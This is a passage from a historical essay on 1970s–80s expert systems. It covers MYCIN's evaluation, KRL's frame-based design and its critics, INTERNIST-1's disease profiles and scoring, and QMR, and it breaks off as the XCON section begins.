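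The judges disagreed with one another so much that an approval rate of 65% is better than it sounds. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the eight judges. The other four preferred to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and marked MYCIN's advice unacceptable. MYCIN also prescribed fewer drugs than the physicians who had treated the patients. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

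Yu and colleagues attributed MYCIN's performance largely to its knowledge base, which they judged more comprehensive on meningitis than most physicians' knowledge. It was also up to date. In one case the best treatment was a drug combination that had appeared only in the latest specialist journals. This kind of advantage lasts only if someone keeps reading the journals and adding rules.

### Good advice that nobody used

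Physicians never used MYCIN routinely, although *Major Lessons from This Work* says the group had wanted a system for hospitals and private practice. The evaluation did not test whether physicians would use it, because the researchers ran MYCIN from prepared summaries and no physician had to answer its questions at a terminal while looking after a patient. Yu and colleagues listed acceptance by physicians, the effect on patient care, cost and legal implications as open questions.

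The group had understood much of the difficulty from the start. By 1974 it had drawn up a list of requirements for a medical adviser, which included speed, ease of use and the ability to explain its advice. It had noticed that physicians rejected programs that did not save them time, and that they most needed advice about unusual problems, often when a patient was acutely ill and they had the least time to spare. MYCIN was better at explaining its advice than at saving time. It asked questions one at a time, and physicians complained that the order was unnatural. The group changed the program to ask for basic facts about a culture together, which meant that it sometimes asked questions a case did not need.

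ONCOCIN's builders set out to overcome the barriers that had kept MYCIN out of the clinic. A comparison with PUFF suggests that these barriers came from how MYCIN fit into physicians' work, which more rules about meningitis would not have changed. PUFF got most of its data from an instrument and produced a document that the laboratory needed anyway, while MYCIN required extra work from busy physicians in return for advice on an occasional problem.

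Knowledge acquisition may still have played some part. MYCIN's rules covered blood infections and meningitis, and a program that covered every common infection might have been worth the trouble of consulting. Extending MYCIN would have meant repeating the slow work with physicians for each new disease. But wider coverage would have helped only if physicians had been willing to use the program, and PUFF was used routinely with 55 rules on one narrow subject, so wide coverage was not essential.

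### What the rules left out

Clancey found a different weakness when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. His tutoring program, GUIDON, could present the rules and question students about them, but students needed to know more than the rules contained. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1983) argued that the rules leave out the structure of the subject, the strategy for working through a diagnosis, and the medical reasons that support each rule.

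The most obvious thing missing from MYCIN's rules was the reasons behind them. One rule advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule is correct, and a program can follow it without knowing that the drug builds up in growing teeth and discolours them. But a student who doesn't know this has to memorize the age limit and cannot judge when it might be sensible to break it. Davis reported that even MYCIN's own experts were occasionally astonished by an old rule that seemed to make little sense, so TEIRESIAS prompted users for a reason whenever they added a rule.

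Some conditions in MYCIN's rules encoded strategy but looked exactly like the medical conditions around them. The first condition of Rule 184, that the organism's category is not known, is not medical evidence for *Pseudomonas*. It makes MYCIN try to establish the family before it guesses at the species. MYCIN's builders did something similar for some rare signs. To keep the program from asking about an unusual skin lesion in every consultation, they added a condition that there must already be some evidence for the organism that causes it. Anyone reading such a rule has to guess which conditions describe disease and which control the program.

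MYCIN's IF-THEN rules had no separate place for a reason or a plan. This omission limits a knowledge base even when its answers are right, because someone who wants to change a rule safely needs to know what each condition is for. Clancey argued that making the hidden knowledge explicit would make the system easier to modify as well as to understand. The physicians could presumably have supplied most of it, since they teach these reasons and habits to their own students, but the engineers had asked for rules. Entering the same kind of rule faster would have reproduced the omission. To fix this, Clancey rebuilt MYCIN as a new program, NEOMYCIN, which separates the procedure for making a diagnosis from the facts about disease.

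## KRL and the effort to get representation right first

Clancey concluded that MYCIN's notation left out much of what its physicians knew. Other researchers had expected this kind of trouble years earlier and wanted to design a better notation before anyone encoded knowledge in it. One of the most ambitious attempts was KRL, the Knowledge Representation Language. Daniel Bobrow of the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (Xerox PARC) and Terry Winograd of Stanford designed it with colleagues, mostly during the summer of 1975. Frames were one of its main influences.

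### What Minsky promised

In the 1974 paper that introduced frames, Minsky complained that most theories in AI and psychology were "too minute, local, and unstructured" to explain common sense. He thought people store knowledge in much larger pieces, such as everything they expect to find in a room. Besides its default values, a frame can hold advice about how to use it, what is likely to happen next, and what to do if that doesn't happen.

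Minsky applied the idea to understanding language, acquiring and retrieving knowledge, and reasoning by analogy. If it worked, it would also make knowledge bases easier to write, since a builder could describe rooms in general once and then enter only what was unusual about a particular room. But the paper was theoretical, and other people had to work out in detail how a program would pick the right frame and tell when it fitted.

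### How KRL worked

*An Overview of KRL* (Bobrow and Winograd, 1976) described a language for "understander systems", such as programs that follow a story or hold a conversation. Notes for a talk at Xerox PARC place KRL between the older approaches of logic, described as "systematic and complete but wrong computationally", and languages that stored knowledge as procedures, described as ad hoc.

A KRL knowledge base is a network of units. Each unit stands for a thing or a kind of thing and holds descriptions of it. The following units come, with small changes and plainer punctuation, from slides for a talk at Xerox PARC:

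```
AirTrip
    traveller:    a Person
    purpose:      an Activity
    origin:       an airport of the traveller's hometown
    destination:  an airport of the place of the purpose

NewYork
    a City with      airports = {LGA, JFK, EWR}

MaryMoe
    a Person with    hometown = Boston, age = 32
    a Lawyer with    certifications = {Massachusetts, Ohio},
                     client = Kodak

Trip1
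    an AirTrip with  traveller = MaryMoe
                     destination = not JFK
                     purpose = a Meeting with place = NewYork
```

AirTrip is a prototype, a description of air trips in general. Trip1 is a particular trip, and its unit describes it by comparison with the prototype and adds details. MaryMoe has two descriptions, one as a person and one as a lawyer, which the designers called perspectives. A travel-planning program can use the first and ignore the second.

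Nobody has entered Mary Moe's destination, but a program can narrow it down. The meeting is in New York, the prototype requires an airport there, and Trip1 rules out JFK, which leaves LaGuardia or Newark. KRL's designers wanted programs to be able to use partial knowledge like this without waiting for a definite value.

KRL programs reasoned mostly by matching. According to design notes from Xerox PARC, the matcher compared two descriptions, called the pattern and the datum. The pattern "a Lawyer with client = Kodak" matched MaryMoe immediately. The pattern "an AirTrip with destination = LGA" was harder to match with Trip1, because the matcher had to go through the prototype and the meeting, and even then could conclude only that the match was possible. How long a program should keep looking depended on what else it had to do, so KRL let programmers set limits and priorities for matching.

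Programmers could also attach small procedures to a unit or slot. Some ran when a value arrived, and others supplied a missing value. For example, a sample knowledge base in Xerox PARC's *The underlying structures of KRL-1* (1979) includes a procedure that guesses a person's sex from their name. An agenda, a list of waiting tasks in order of priority, determined what ran next.

### Nine small projects

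Four members of the group wrote most of the first version, KRL-0, in about two months. Over the next six months, people working on test projects added many more pieces. *Experience with KRL-0* (Bobrow and Winograd, 1977) describes nine projects, each of which took 3 to 15 person-weeks.

| Project | Who did it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptarithmetic | Terry Winograd, Paul Martin | Program that solved puzzles in which letters stand for digits |
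| SAM | David Levy | Program that summarized two short stories and answered simple questions about them |
| Medical diagnosis | Members of the KRL group | Diagnosis program |
| LEGAL | Jonathan King | Part of a legal reasoning system from an earlier doctoral thesis |
| ARCHES | Paul Martin | Program that learned concepts, based on earlier work on recognizing visual scenes |
| COIL | Wendy Lehnert | Program that drew inferences about objects while processing English |
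| FLOW | Daniel Bobrow, Donald Norman | Sketch of a program that simulated human recall, including errors |
| PHYSIOLOGY | Brian Smith | Sketch of a program to reason about processes in the body |
| KINSHIP | Henry Thompson | Paper that used the notation to compare family terms in English and Sherpa |

The cryptarithmetic program shows best how the parts worked together. One of its puzzles was DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. The program had a unit for each column of the sum and each letter. On this puzzle the reasoning would run roughly as follows:

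1. In the rightmost column, D + D = T. Once both values of 5 are in place, an attached procedure adds them, gives T the value 0 and carries 1 to the next column.
2. That column is L + L + 1 = R, so R must be odd. The program adds "odd" to the description of R.
3. In the leftmost column, 5 + G = R, so R is also greater than 5. That leaves 7 or 9.
4. Another column reads O + E = O, so E must be 0 or 9. T is already 0, so E is 9.
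5. Whenever a letter gains a new description, a procedure compares it with every unused digit. Only 7 now fits R, so the program assigns it.

The agenda had seven levels of priority. Recording the consequences of a new value came first, brute-force trial and error came sixth, and giving up came last. If only two values remained for a letter and nothing else was waiting, the program assumed one and kept all the conclusions that followed separate from the facts, in case the guess was wrong. Bobrow and Winograd called the scheme of levels "rather ad hoc", but it worked on several puzzles.

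The strategies were ordinary Lisp procedures that used the KRL units only as a store of data. Much of the program's knowledge of how to solve these puzzles was therefore not in KRL.

SAM had similar limits. Levy reproduced the simpler abilities of a program by Roger Schank's group that interpreted stories using scripts, or stereotyped sequences of events. Levy's version parsed an English story with an existing parser, matched its events with those in the script, and used the result to work out references to things the story had not mentioned. It answered in English, but the user had to enter questions in the program's internal notation.

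These projects held very little knowledge, and much of it was second-hand, because several of them rebuilt earlier programs whose builders had already chosen the concepts. The KRL group did not try to make any of the programs robust, or usable by anyone except its author. PUFF took its engineers about as long as one of these projects, and a hospital used it every day. The comparison is a little unfair because PUFF's builders had a finished shell, while the KRL group was testing its tools as it built them.

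### What broke

Bobrow and Winograd deliberately wrote more about their difficulties and disappointments than about their successes. The PHYSIOLOGY sketch exposed gaps in how KRL-0 could describe time and cause. It also showed that KRL-0 needed to separate information by viewpoint more firmly, so that a program could consider the heart as a pump without searching through details of its anatomy. For KINSHIP, Thompson needed a simpler notation to explain the encoded terms to people outside computer science.

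When a problem was too specialized for KRL or beyond its design, programmers worked around it in Lisp or, if they could not, reduced what the program was supposed to do. The Lisp workarounds sometimes interfered with other parts of KRL in confusing ways. Nobody finished the manual, so programmers had to ask the implementers or read the source code.

KRL-0's most basic problem was that its notation had no precise meaning. It offered many forms of description, with only an intuitive guide to when to use each. According to Xerox PARC's 1979 document on the next version, the designers had gone through the combinations of forms that the matcher might meet and specified exactly what it should do for some of them. For the others, it only sent a signal naming the combination, and the programmer had to decide what happened next. Two programmers could therefore write the same description and get different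 conclusions from it, which would be a serious fault in a knowledge base that many people fill over several years.

The group's remedy was KRL-1, which was to have a formal account of what each description meant. By June 1979, according to a paper from Xerox PARC, the designers were treating KRL as a representation system, a theory of description and a programming language at once. They had also become more modest about what the language would provide. In a statement in HOPL's *KRL*, an entry in an online history of programming languages, Bobrow listed the layers a conversation program needs. KRL-1 would supply only the bottom two, a system for storing descriptions and running programs, and the basic reasoning strategies above it. The builder would still have to write everything about time, causes, plans, English grammar and the subject of the conversation, which is most of the work of acquiring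 knowledge.

The group retired KRL-0 when the tests were over. In 1979 Paul Martin, who had built ARCHES, needed a working KRL for a thesis and had to write one. A note from SAIL (1979), the Stanford AI laboratory's computer, calls it "nano-KRL" because of its limited features. In an oral history quoted in the encyclopedia article *KRL (programming language)*, Winograd later said that the designers had wanted a language that was easy to read, worked like human memory and had a well-defined meaning, as logic does. Winograd thought it "bogged down under the weight of trying to satisfy all those things".

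### The argument with Lehnert and Wilks

Wendy Lehnert, who had built COIL, and Yorick Wilks, another researcher in language understanding, published *A Critical Perspective on KRL* (1979). They argued that KRL was a theory of knowledge as well as a programming language, and that its designers had presented the theory's commitments as neutral conveniences. In their view, newcomers would adopt KRL's approach without noticing what they had given up.

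This criticism challenged a central aim of the project, since one of KRL's stated premises was that a representation language should provide flexible tools and avoid commitments about particular areas of knowledge. But another premise was that reasoning consists mostly of comparing new things with stored prototypes. A medical programmer who accepted it would tend to describe diseases by their typical cases, even where the physicians thought in terms of causes, and KRL-0 could not express causes well.

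Bobrow and Winograd replied in the same issue of the journal. In the opening, which HOPL reprints, they praised much of the critique as an excellent explanation of KRL's features and problems. They considered other parts "confused or wrong" and spent most of the reply on those. Winograd (1978) had already responded to Wilks by setting out the main choices in designing a notation and the advantages and disadvantages of each, without trying to show that any of them was right. To go further, somebody would have had to use two notations for the same large task and compare the results. KRL's small projects could not provide such a comparison.

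### The case for representation as the real limit

A stronger case for putting representation first is that existing notations could not express some knowledge that people can state easily. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, had long argued for using logic to record facts independently of how a program would use them. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1986), he noted, for example, that MYCIN's notation could not express that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body.

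McCarthy's other example was the definition that a container is sterile if it is sealed against bacteria and all the bacteria in it are dead. Given that heating kills bacteria, anyone can see that heating a sealed container sterilizes it. The rule-based systems of the time could not draw this conclusion, because their engines applied a rule by replacing its variables with particular, named things. Such an engine could check one named bacterium at a time, but nobody has a list of the bacteria in a jar, so it could never establish that all of them were dead. An expert could state this knowledge in a minute, so a faster way of entering rules would not have helped.

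McCarthy accepted that these restrictions made programs relatively fast. They also mattered little for MYCIN's own task of prescribing drugs. But he was concerned with a general store of common sense that any program could use, covering such things as what happens when objects move and how buying and selling work. He called finding a language for it "the key problem of generality in AI".

In *The Naive Physics Manifesto* (1979), the British AI researcher Patrick Hayes proposed writing down in logic a large part of what everyone knows about the physical world, such as how things support one another, move, break and spill. Researchers had mostly worked on toy problems, and Hayes thought that a notation made for a toy problem could succeed by exploiting the problem's simplicity. He therefore wanted the new work to cover a wide area in detail, and he did not want the needs of a running program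 to shape it too early.

Liquids show why Hayes expected the notation to be hard. Everybody knows what happens when a cup of coffee tips over, so nobody needs to interview an expert. But liquid has no shape of its own, and two amounts of it merge when they meet, so it is unclear what "the coffee" refers to after it has spilled or someone has topped up the cup. In a companion paper, Hayes identified a body of liquid partly by the space that contains it, so a lake can remain the same lake while its water changes. This is a problem of representation, and it would remain even if elicitation were effortless. But Hayes offered a research plan and some worked fragments, which cannot show how well the categories would work once thousands of other facts depended on them.

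### Defaults and definitions

Brachman's complaint about frames was more precise. He argued that defaults alone cannot define anything. His 1985 paper, *I Lied About the Trees*, takes its title from a riddle: what is big and grey, has a trunk and lives in the trees? The answer is an elephant, and the person asking lied about the trees. Many frame systems similarly let a builder cancel any inherited property. Their notation would let someone enter a brick as a kind of elephant and then cancel the trunk, the legs and the fact of being alive.

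Brachman wanted notations to keep defaults, which people plainly use, but to have definitions as well. KL-ONE, a language he had started in the 1970s, was built around definitions. Brachman and Schmolze (1985), in *An Overview of the KL-ONE Knowledge Representation System*, emphasized its ability to build complex descriptions from simpler ones and to classify them. For example, a builder might define a parent as a person with at least one child, and a mother of three as a woman with exactly three children. If the system already knows that women are people, its classifier can work out that every mother of three is a parent and place the new category under the old one, so nobody has to enter that link. If having at least one child were merely typical of parents, the classifier could not draw that conclusion.

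Definitions can therefore make entries clearer and reduce the work of acquisition, but they suit some subjects much better than others. Parenthood has a definition, whereas most diseases and kinds of furniture do not, and physicians often reason from what is usually true. Levesque and Brachman also wanted to restrict definition-based languages so that classification would stay fast and correct. Doyle and Patil (1991) objected in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation* that these restrictions were so severe that a supposedly general-purpose system would no longer be generally useful. They preferred languages that could express everything, with approximate classification that could use defaults.

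### Notations without systems

*Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), a short, funny paper by Drew McDermott, had already attacked the habits that let such disputes go on for so long. McDermott counted himself among the guilty. His best-known target was the "wishful mnemonic", such as naming a procedure UNDERSTAND, which assumes what the program is supposed to demonstrate. He suggested renaming the procedure something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still impressed.

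The same test applies to a notation. If every "Lawyer" in the KRL example above becomes G0034 and every "client" becomes G0035, a program can still retrieve the fact that Mary Moe is a G0034 whose G0035 is Kodak. The program's knowledge of lawyers consists of what its other units and procedures do with those labels, which in a small example is almost nothing. On this view, researchers cannot judge a notation until a program has used it for something difficult.

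McDermott also disliked reports that described a grand design and then mentioned that only a preliminary version existed. Later researchers could not tell whether the design had failed. He wanted carefully documented failures instead, and Bobrow and Winograd's paper on KRL-0 comes close to being one.

The Unit Package, a frame language from the same period as KRL, began as part of MOLGEN, a Stanford project to plan experiments in molecular genetics, so the application came first (Stefik 1979). Like KRL, it has units for individuals and classes, and can also represent things that are not yet fully determined. Its builders needed it for planning, and by 1979 several other AI projects had adopted it. This favours McDermott's approach, though an early application also shapes the language. The Unit Package copied inherited facts explicitly into each unit, which later users might not want.

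In 1986, Wilensky observed in *Some Problems and Proposals for Knowledge Representation* that researchers agreed representation was central but disagreed about what form it should take, what principles it should follow, and even what it was for. People who thought representation was the real obstacle could take this as proof that the problem was unsolved. McDermott's argument suggests that researchers had no agreed way to reject a bad notation because so few notations had to support a large system.

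### What KRL can settle

KRL is weak evidence for either side. Its users could write the knowledge for two short stories in a few weeks, so the work of entering knowledge was too small to become the limit. The designers also did most of the testing themselves and could write Lisp code whenever the notation was inadequate. A physician or chemist working without a programmer could not have done that, so the small programs may have hidden some of KRL's faults.

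The KRL experiments showed that a notation can prove inadequate while a knowledge base is still small. The gaps in describing time and cause appeared in a sketch, and adding entries would not have filled them. But builders can sometimes close such a gap, as DENDRAL's group did by moving its chemists' knowledge into rules.

To find out whether notation or time is the greater limit at scale, builders would have to fill a large knowledge base in one notation and record how often the notation could not express what they knew, and how often it could but nobody had time to write it down. KRL never reached that scale. Cyc did, but its builders moved from frames toward logic along the way.

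## INTERNIST-1 and the attempt to cover internal medicine

INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program that a group at the University of Pittsburgh began in the early 1970s, provides some evidence on whether notation or labour is the greater limit in a large knowledge base. MYCIN and PUFF each dealt with a handful of conditions, but INTERNIST-1's builders wanted to cover all of internal medicine, the specialty that diagnoses and treats adults' diseases without surgery.

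Jack Myers, the physician who started the project, had a national reputation for solving difficult cases. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, he wrote that he started it because internal medicine had outgrown what one person could know, and because busy physicians often failed to think of the right diagnosis even when they knew the relevant facts, especially if the disease was unusual. Harry Pople, a computer scientist, and Randolph Miller, then a medical student, joined him.

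### A first program that knew too much

Pople had Myers work through dozens of published cases and explain every step. Pople used these sessions to write a program that reasoned from anatomy and disease mechanisms, represented as a network of causes and effects. It was slow and often got stuck in loops. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalled that each extra finding multiplied its running time. The program also kept searching for a single explanation when a patient had two unrelated diseases.

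The program had the right sort of knowledge but took too long to draw inferences from it. Myers thought Pople had included too much detail, because a diagnostician consciously thinks about anatomy in only a minority of cases. The group dropped most of the causes and gave each disease a plain list of findings instead.

### Profiles and points

A disease's list of findings, called its profile, includes symptoms, physical signs, laboratory results and facts about the patient's history, each with two numbers. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, estimates how strongly the finding suggests the disease. A 0 means the finding is too common to suggest anything, and a 5 means it occurs only in this disease. The frequency, from 1 to 5, estimates how often patients with the disease have the finding. Each finding also has a third number, its import, which is the same for every disease. It runs from 1,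 for something a physician can easily ignore, to 5, for something the final diagnosis must explain.

INTERNIST-1 converts these numbers into points. It adds 1, 4, 10, 20, 40 or 80 points for each finding that the disease explains, depending on the finding's evoking strength. It subtracts 1, 4, 7, 15 or 30 for each finding that is on the profile but that the patient is known not to have, depending on its frequency. It subtracts 2, 6, 10, 20 or 40 for each finding that the patient has but the profile lacks, depending on its import.

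Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, printed the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver caused by drinking. An invented patient would score as follows:

| Finding | In the patient? | Number that applies | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic alcoholism | Yes | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
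| Tenderness over the liver | Yes | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Jaundice | Yes | Evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Loss of appetite | Yes | Evoking strength 0 | +1 |
| Fever | No | Frequency 4 | −15 |
| Massively enlarged spleen | Yes, but not on the profile | Import 5 | −40 |
| **Total** | | | **−30** |

A score of −30 does not rule out alcoholic hepatitis, because only its score relative to other diseases matters. INTERNIST-1 concludes a diagnosis when the disease scores at least 90 points more than its nearest competitor, slightly more than the 80 points a disease gets for a finding that occurs in no other disease. Two diseases are competitors if together they explain no more of the patient's findings than one of them explains alone. A blood disease that explained the spleen but not the tender liver would not compete with alcoholic hepatitis, since the patient might have both.

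If no disease has a large enough lead, the program asks questions. When there are many close competitors, it asks about findings that nearly always occur in them, since the absence of such a finding counts against a disease. When one disease is well ahead, it asks about findings that point strongly to that disease. After reaching a conclusion, it sets aside the findings it has explained, gives bonus points to related diseases and starts again on the rest. Myers remembered a case in which it made eleven correct diagnoses.

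*Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems* (Pople, 1982) describes a test of this method by a researcher named Sherman, who ran two procedures on the same knowledge base of birth defects. One copied INTERNIST-1, and the other accepted any diagnosis whose own score passed a fixed threshold. The INTERNIST-1 procedure reached the right answer in 34 of 35 cases and the other in 30. The difference was not statistically significant, so this small test is consistent with Feigenbaum's view that knowledge matters more than the method of inference, but can't establish it.

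### What a profile cost

Myers had a photographic memory and could have supplied much of the knowledge himself, but he insisted on published evidence. A finding could go into a profile only if two separate groups of researchers had reported it in their own patients.

A contributor, often a senior medical student, chose a disease and read the textbooks, then 50 to 250 journal articles. This took two to four weeks of full-time work. After consulting specialists about inconsistencies, the contributor had a list of about 85 findings and links to eight or ten related diseases. Myers then led a seminar to compare the draft with profiles of similar diseases. For example, if the tuberculosis profile covered the urinary tract and the profile of a widespread fungal infection did not, the contributor went back to the library to find out whether the diseases really differed.

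Myers then tested each new profile on a textbook case, followed by harder ones. After a wrong diagnosis he looked for gaps in the knowledge base, but he changed an entry only if the literature supported the change. The project ran about 2,000 test cases in its first two decades.

By 1982 the knowledge base had over 500 profiles and about 3,550 findings, and Miller and colleagues put the work at 15 person-years. That is about a week and a half per profile, less than the two to four weeks that Miller gave for the reading alone. Perhaps early profiles were shorter, or the total left out some volunteers' time. Even at two to four weeks for a profile of 85 findings, contributors recorded about four to eight findings a working day, each with two numbers and supporting evidence, while PUFF's engineers averaged about one rule a day. INTERNIST-1 took so much work because internal medicine has so many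 diseases, not because the contributors were slow.

The difficulty also differed from the one Feigenbaum emphasized, because most of this knowledge was already in print and nobody had to elicit it from experts. The literature rarely contained the figures needed to calculate evoking strengths, however, so Myers and other senior clinicians estimated them. Estimating became easier once about half the knowledge base existed, because contributors could compare a new number with those already assigned to other diseases with the same finding.

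### Why gaps cost more in diagnosis

A narrow program can leave out most of medicine without harm. PUFF has no rules about kidneys, for example, and physicians don't consult it about them. But a physician who doesn't yet know what disease a patient has cannot know which narrow program covers it.

A missing profile can also lead to a wrong diagnosis, because other diseases still earn points for explaining the patient's findings. Pople counted the ability to reach a diagnosis by ruling out competing diseases, even without a decisive test, among INTERNIST-1's great strengths. This reasoning is sound only if the right disease is among the candidates.

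Complete coverage matters even more when patients have several diseases. Miller and colleagues estimated that the profiles covered 70% to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a difficult case involves three major diagnoses and the gaps fall at random, the chance that all three have profiles is about 42% at 75% coverage (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), 73% at 90%, and 86% at 95%. The last profiles therefore add more than the earlier ones. Raising coverage from 75% to 80% would make another 9% of such cases solvable, while raising it from 95% to 100% would add another 14%.

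Gaps inside a profile matter too. Myers called the need for a complete and accurate knowledge base the most important lesson of the 1970s, because the program assumes that a disease cannot cause any finding missing from its profile. If an enlarged spleen did belong on the alcoholic hepatitis profile, with an evoking strength of 1, and the contributor forgot it, the disease would lose 40 points for the patient in the table instead of gaining 4. That 44-point difference is nearly half the lead that INTERNIST-1 needs to reach a conclusion.

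Contributors also could not make every list as long as possible, because diseases that affect the whole body have long profiles, which gave them an unfair advantage over diseases of a single organ. The group had to divide lupus, for example, into parts, so that its effects on the kidney competed with other kidney diseases and its effects on the brain with other brain diseases.

### Nineteen hard cases

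For the 1982 evaluation, Miller and colleagues used Massachusetts General Hospital cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as diagnostic exercises. In each one, an invited expert, the discussant, reasons through the case before a pathologist gives the diagnosis. The group chose cases from 1969, a year it had never used for testing, and did not change the knowledge base during the trial.

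The evaluation excluded 23 of the 42 cases reviewed because at least one major diagnosis in each had no profile in INTERNIST-1. The remaining 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses. INTERNIST-1 received only the findings the discussant had been given. A diagnosis counted as definitive if the program or physician stated it outright, and as tentative if it came first on an unresolved list.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital's clinicians | Discussants |
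|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, definitive | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnosed a disease the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-1 found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, compared with 28 for the clinicians and 35 for the discussants. This is impressive for a program that adds up points, and in 11 of its 18 misses the clinicians, the discussant or both also missed the diagnosis. The reference diagnoses were more reliable than the judges' opinions used to evaluate MYCIN, since most came from pathologists.

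But removing the 23 cases helped the program considerably, because it could not have found every major diagnosis in any of them. A physician consulting it could not have removed such cases in advance. Somebody had also already examined each patient and written up the findings, which is a large part of a diagnostician's work. Miller and colleagues concluded that INTERNIST-1 was not reliable enough for clinical use.

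### Errors that more profiles would not fix

The group had removed the cases with missing profiles, so the errors in the other 19 had different causes. Some were ordinary acquisition mistakes, such as leaving a finding off a profile or choosing a number badly. Others came from limits on what a profile could express.

The most common fault, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. Once INTERNIST-1 concluded that a patient had a disease, it attributed every one of the patient's findings on that disease's profile to the disease, but profiles included things that bring on a disease as well as its effects. In one case, the program concluded that the patient had hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of the brain caused by liver failure, and attributed the patient's low potassium to it. Low potassium can help bring on the encephalopathy, so the program should have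 looked for a separate cause of the low potassium.

In another of Pople's examples, high pressure in the veins around the liver can make a patient vomit blood, but only if it has first produced swollen veins in the gullet. The profile lists both findings but not the connection between them. If a patient vomits blood but has no swollen veins, the program still treats the bleeding as explained by the high pressure and stops looking for its real source.

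Three errors came from ignoring time. Miller later illustrated the problem with appendicitis, in which pain typically begins around the navel, moves to the lower right of the abdomen within hours and is followed by fever. A patient with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, might have had fever and lower-right pain for years before any pain near the navel. INTERNIST-1 would receive almost the same list of findings for both patients, apart from the word "acute" or "chronic".

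The program made two more errors because it failed to recognize severity. Its lack of anatomical knowledge also caused problems. In one patient, something was pressing on the stomach, and the program could not tell whether it was the pancreas or the liver. It diagnosed liver cancer when the patient had an inflamed pancreas.

Aliferis, Cooper and colleagues pointed out in *A Temporal Analysis of QMR* (1996) that a few errors in 19 unusually hard cases are weak evidence about ordinary patients. They studied QMR, a later program that used the same knowledge base. Of its 4,431 findings, 776 already referred to time in their wording, such as taking a particular drug before the illness began. They then took 105 consecutive hospital patients and excluded 35, some because of missing diagnoses. Among the rest, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 0.7 times as high in cases whose records contained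 more information about time as in cases with less, but the plausible range ran from 0.27 to 1.83. Aliferis and colleagues concluded that the simple treatment of time did no harm. Their sample was too small to show that, though it does suggest that timing was a smaller problem than the 1982 errors implied.

The Pittsburgh group planned to fix many of these faults in INTERNIST-1's successor, CADUCEUS, by putting intermediate states between diseases and findings. For example, bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice, usually appears in the urine when one form of it is high in the blood, so INTERNIST-1 in effect counted the same evidence twice when it scored both findings. CADUCEUS would count it once, using a single state for disturbed bilirubin. A disease could also explain a finding only if the state that produces the finding was present.

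Pople's new version brought back the causes that the group had removed from its first program, and someone would have to enter them for hundreds of diseases. The medical literature had no standard way to describe how an illness develops or how severe it is, so contributors could not look these things up as they had looked up findings. According to Miller, Myers said that he had already given ten years to the knowledge base and did not have another "person-century" left for the new version.

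INTERNIST-1's problems with representation and knowledge acquisition were therefore connected, and neither alone explains the program's limits. The choice of notation largely determined how much work it took to describe each disease. Lists of findings were easy enough to compile for 500 diseases, but they caused errors that more lists would not fix. The richer notation was meant to fix those errors, but it required far more work for each disease.

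### Quick Medical Reference

Miller and Myers kept the existing profiles and changed how physicians used them. A full INTERNIST-1 consultation took 60 to 90 minutes and required an account on a computer at Stanford. The user also had to enter findings in exact phrases, such as ABDOMEN PAIN RIGHT UPPER QUADRANT. Miller came to think few physicians with a hard case needed a program to take over the whole diagnosis.

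Quick Medical Reference (QMR) ran on a personal computer, accepted abbreviations and answered smaller questions in seconds. A physician could look up which findings best confirm a suspected disease, or enter a few findings and see what might cause them. Given fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, it listed 135 possibilities, starting with an infection of the heart's lining. In *An Appraisal of INTERNIST-I*, Wolfram (1994) judged the knowledge base to be the project's main result and thought QMR would succeed best as an electronic textbook.

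The project also tested whether other people could build profiles as Myers's group did. Nunzia Giuse and colleagues asked clinical experts at seven distant sites to write a profile of the same disease, an abscess next to the kidney, using the same 109 articles and the same software for entering findings. Miller reported that the results were remarkably similar. The study covered only one disease and didn't test whether the experts would have found the same articles, but it shows that trained people can extract much the same profile from the same evidence, which is useful for anyone planning to divide the work.

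Upkeep was manageable because Myers had chosen knowledge that changes slowly. The best treatment may change within a few years, but the symptoms of an untreated disease stay much the same for decades. Miller estimated that 1% to 3% of a typical profile's findings changed each year. Miller et al. described QMR as covering about 600 diseases with an average of 85 findings each, which implies roughly 500 to 1,500 changes a year in the whole knowledge base. The group also reviewed the literature on each disease every five to ten years. By 2010, construction and upkeep together had taken about 50 person-years. Builders of industrial expert systems often had to keep up with much faster change.

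Despite this work, QMR was not clearly better than its rivals. Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems*, tested it and three other commercial programs on 105 difficult cases based on real patients, and no program did best on every measure.

A member of the team had formed a company in 1990 to sell QMR, and First Databank, a subsidiary of the publisher Hearst, bought the company a year or two later. Sales eventually faltered, and by 2010 QMR was no longer on the market. Miller hypothesized that poor training was to blame. At medical conferences, the project team had found that capable physicians could not use QMR productively after an hour's lecture. They needed to work on their own problems with an experienced user beside them, and the team's tutorials took three half-days. Miller's explanation is only a hypothesis from one of QMR's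 creators, but it points to the same obstacle that had kept MYCIN out of the clinic: physicians had to find the time to learn the system, even though its knowledge base now covered most of internal medicine.

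## XCON, GARVAN-ES1 and the cost of upkeep

Diseases change slowly enough that INTERNIST-1's contributors could keep up with them. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, had a harder time with XCON, an expert system that worked out how to assemble its computers, because each new part in the company's catalogue could require new entries. Making XCON good enough to use took less than a person-year, but keeping it that way required a permanent staff.

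### The task and the rules

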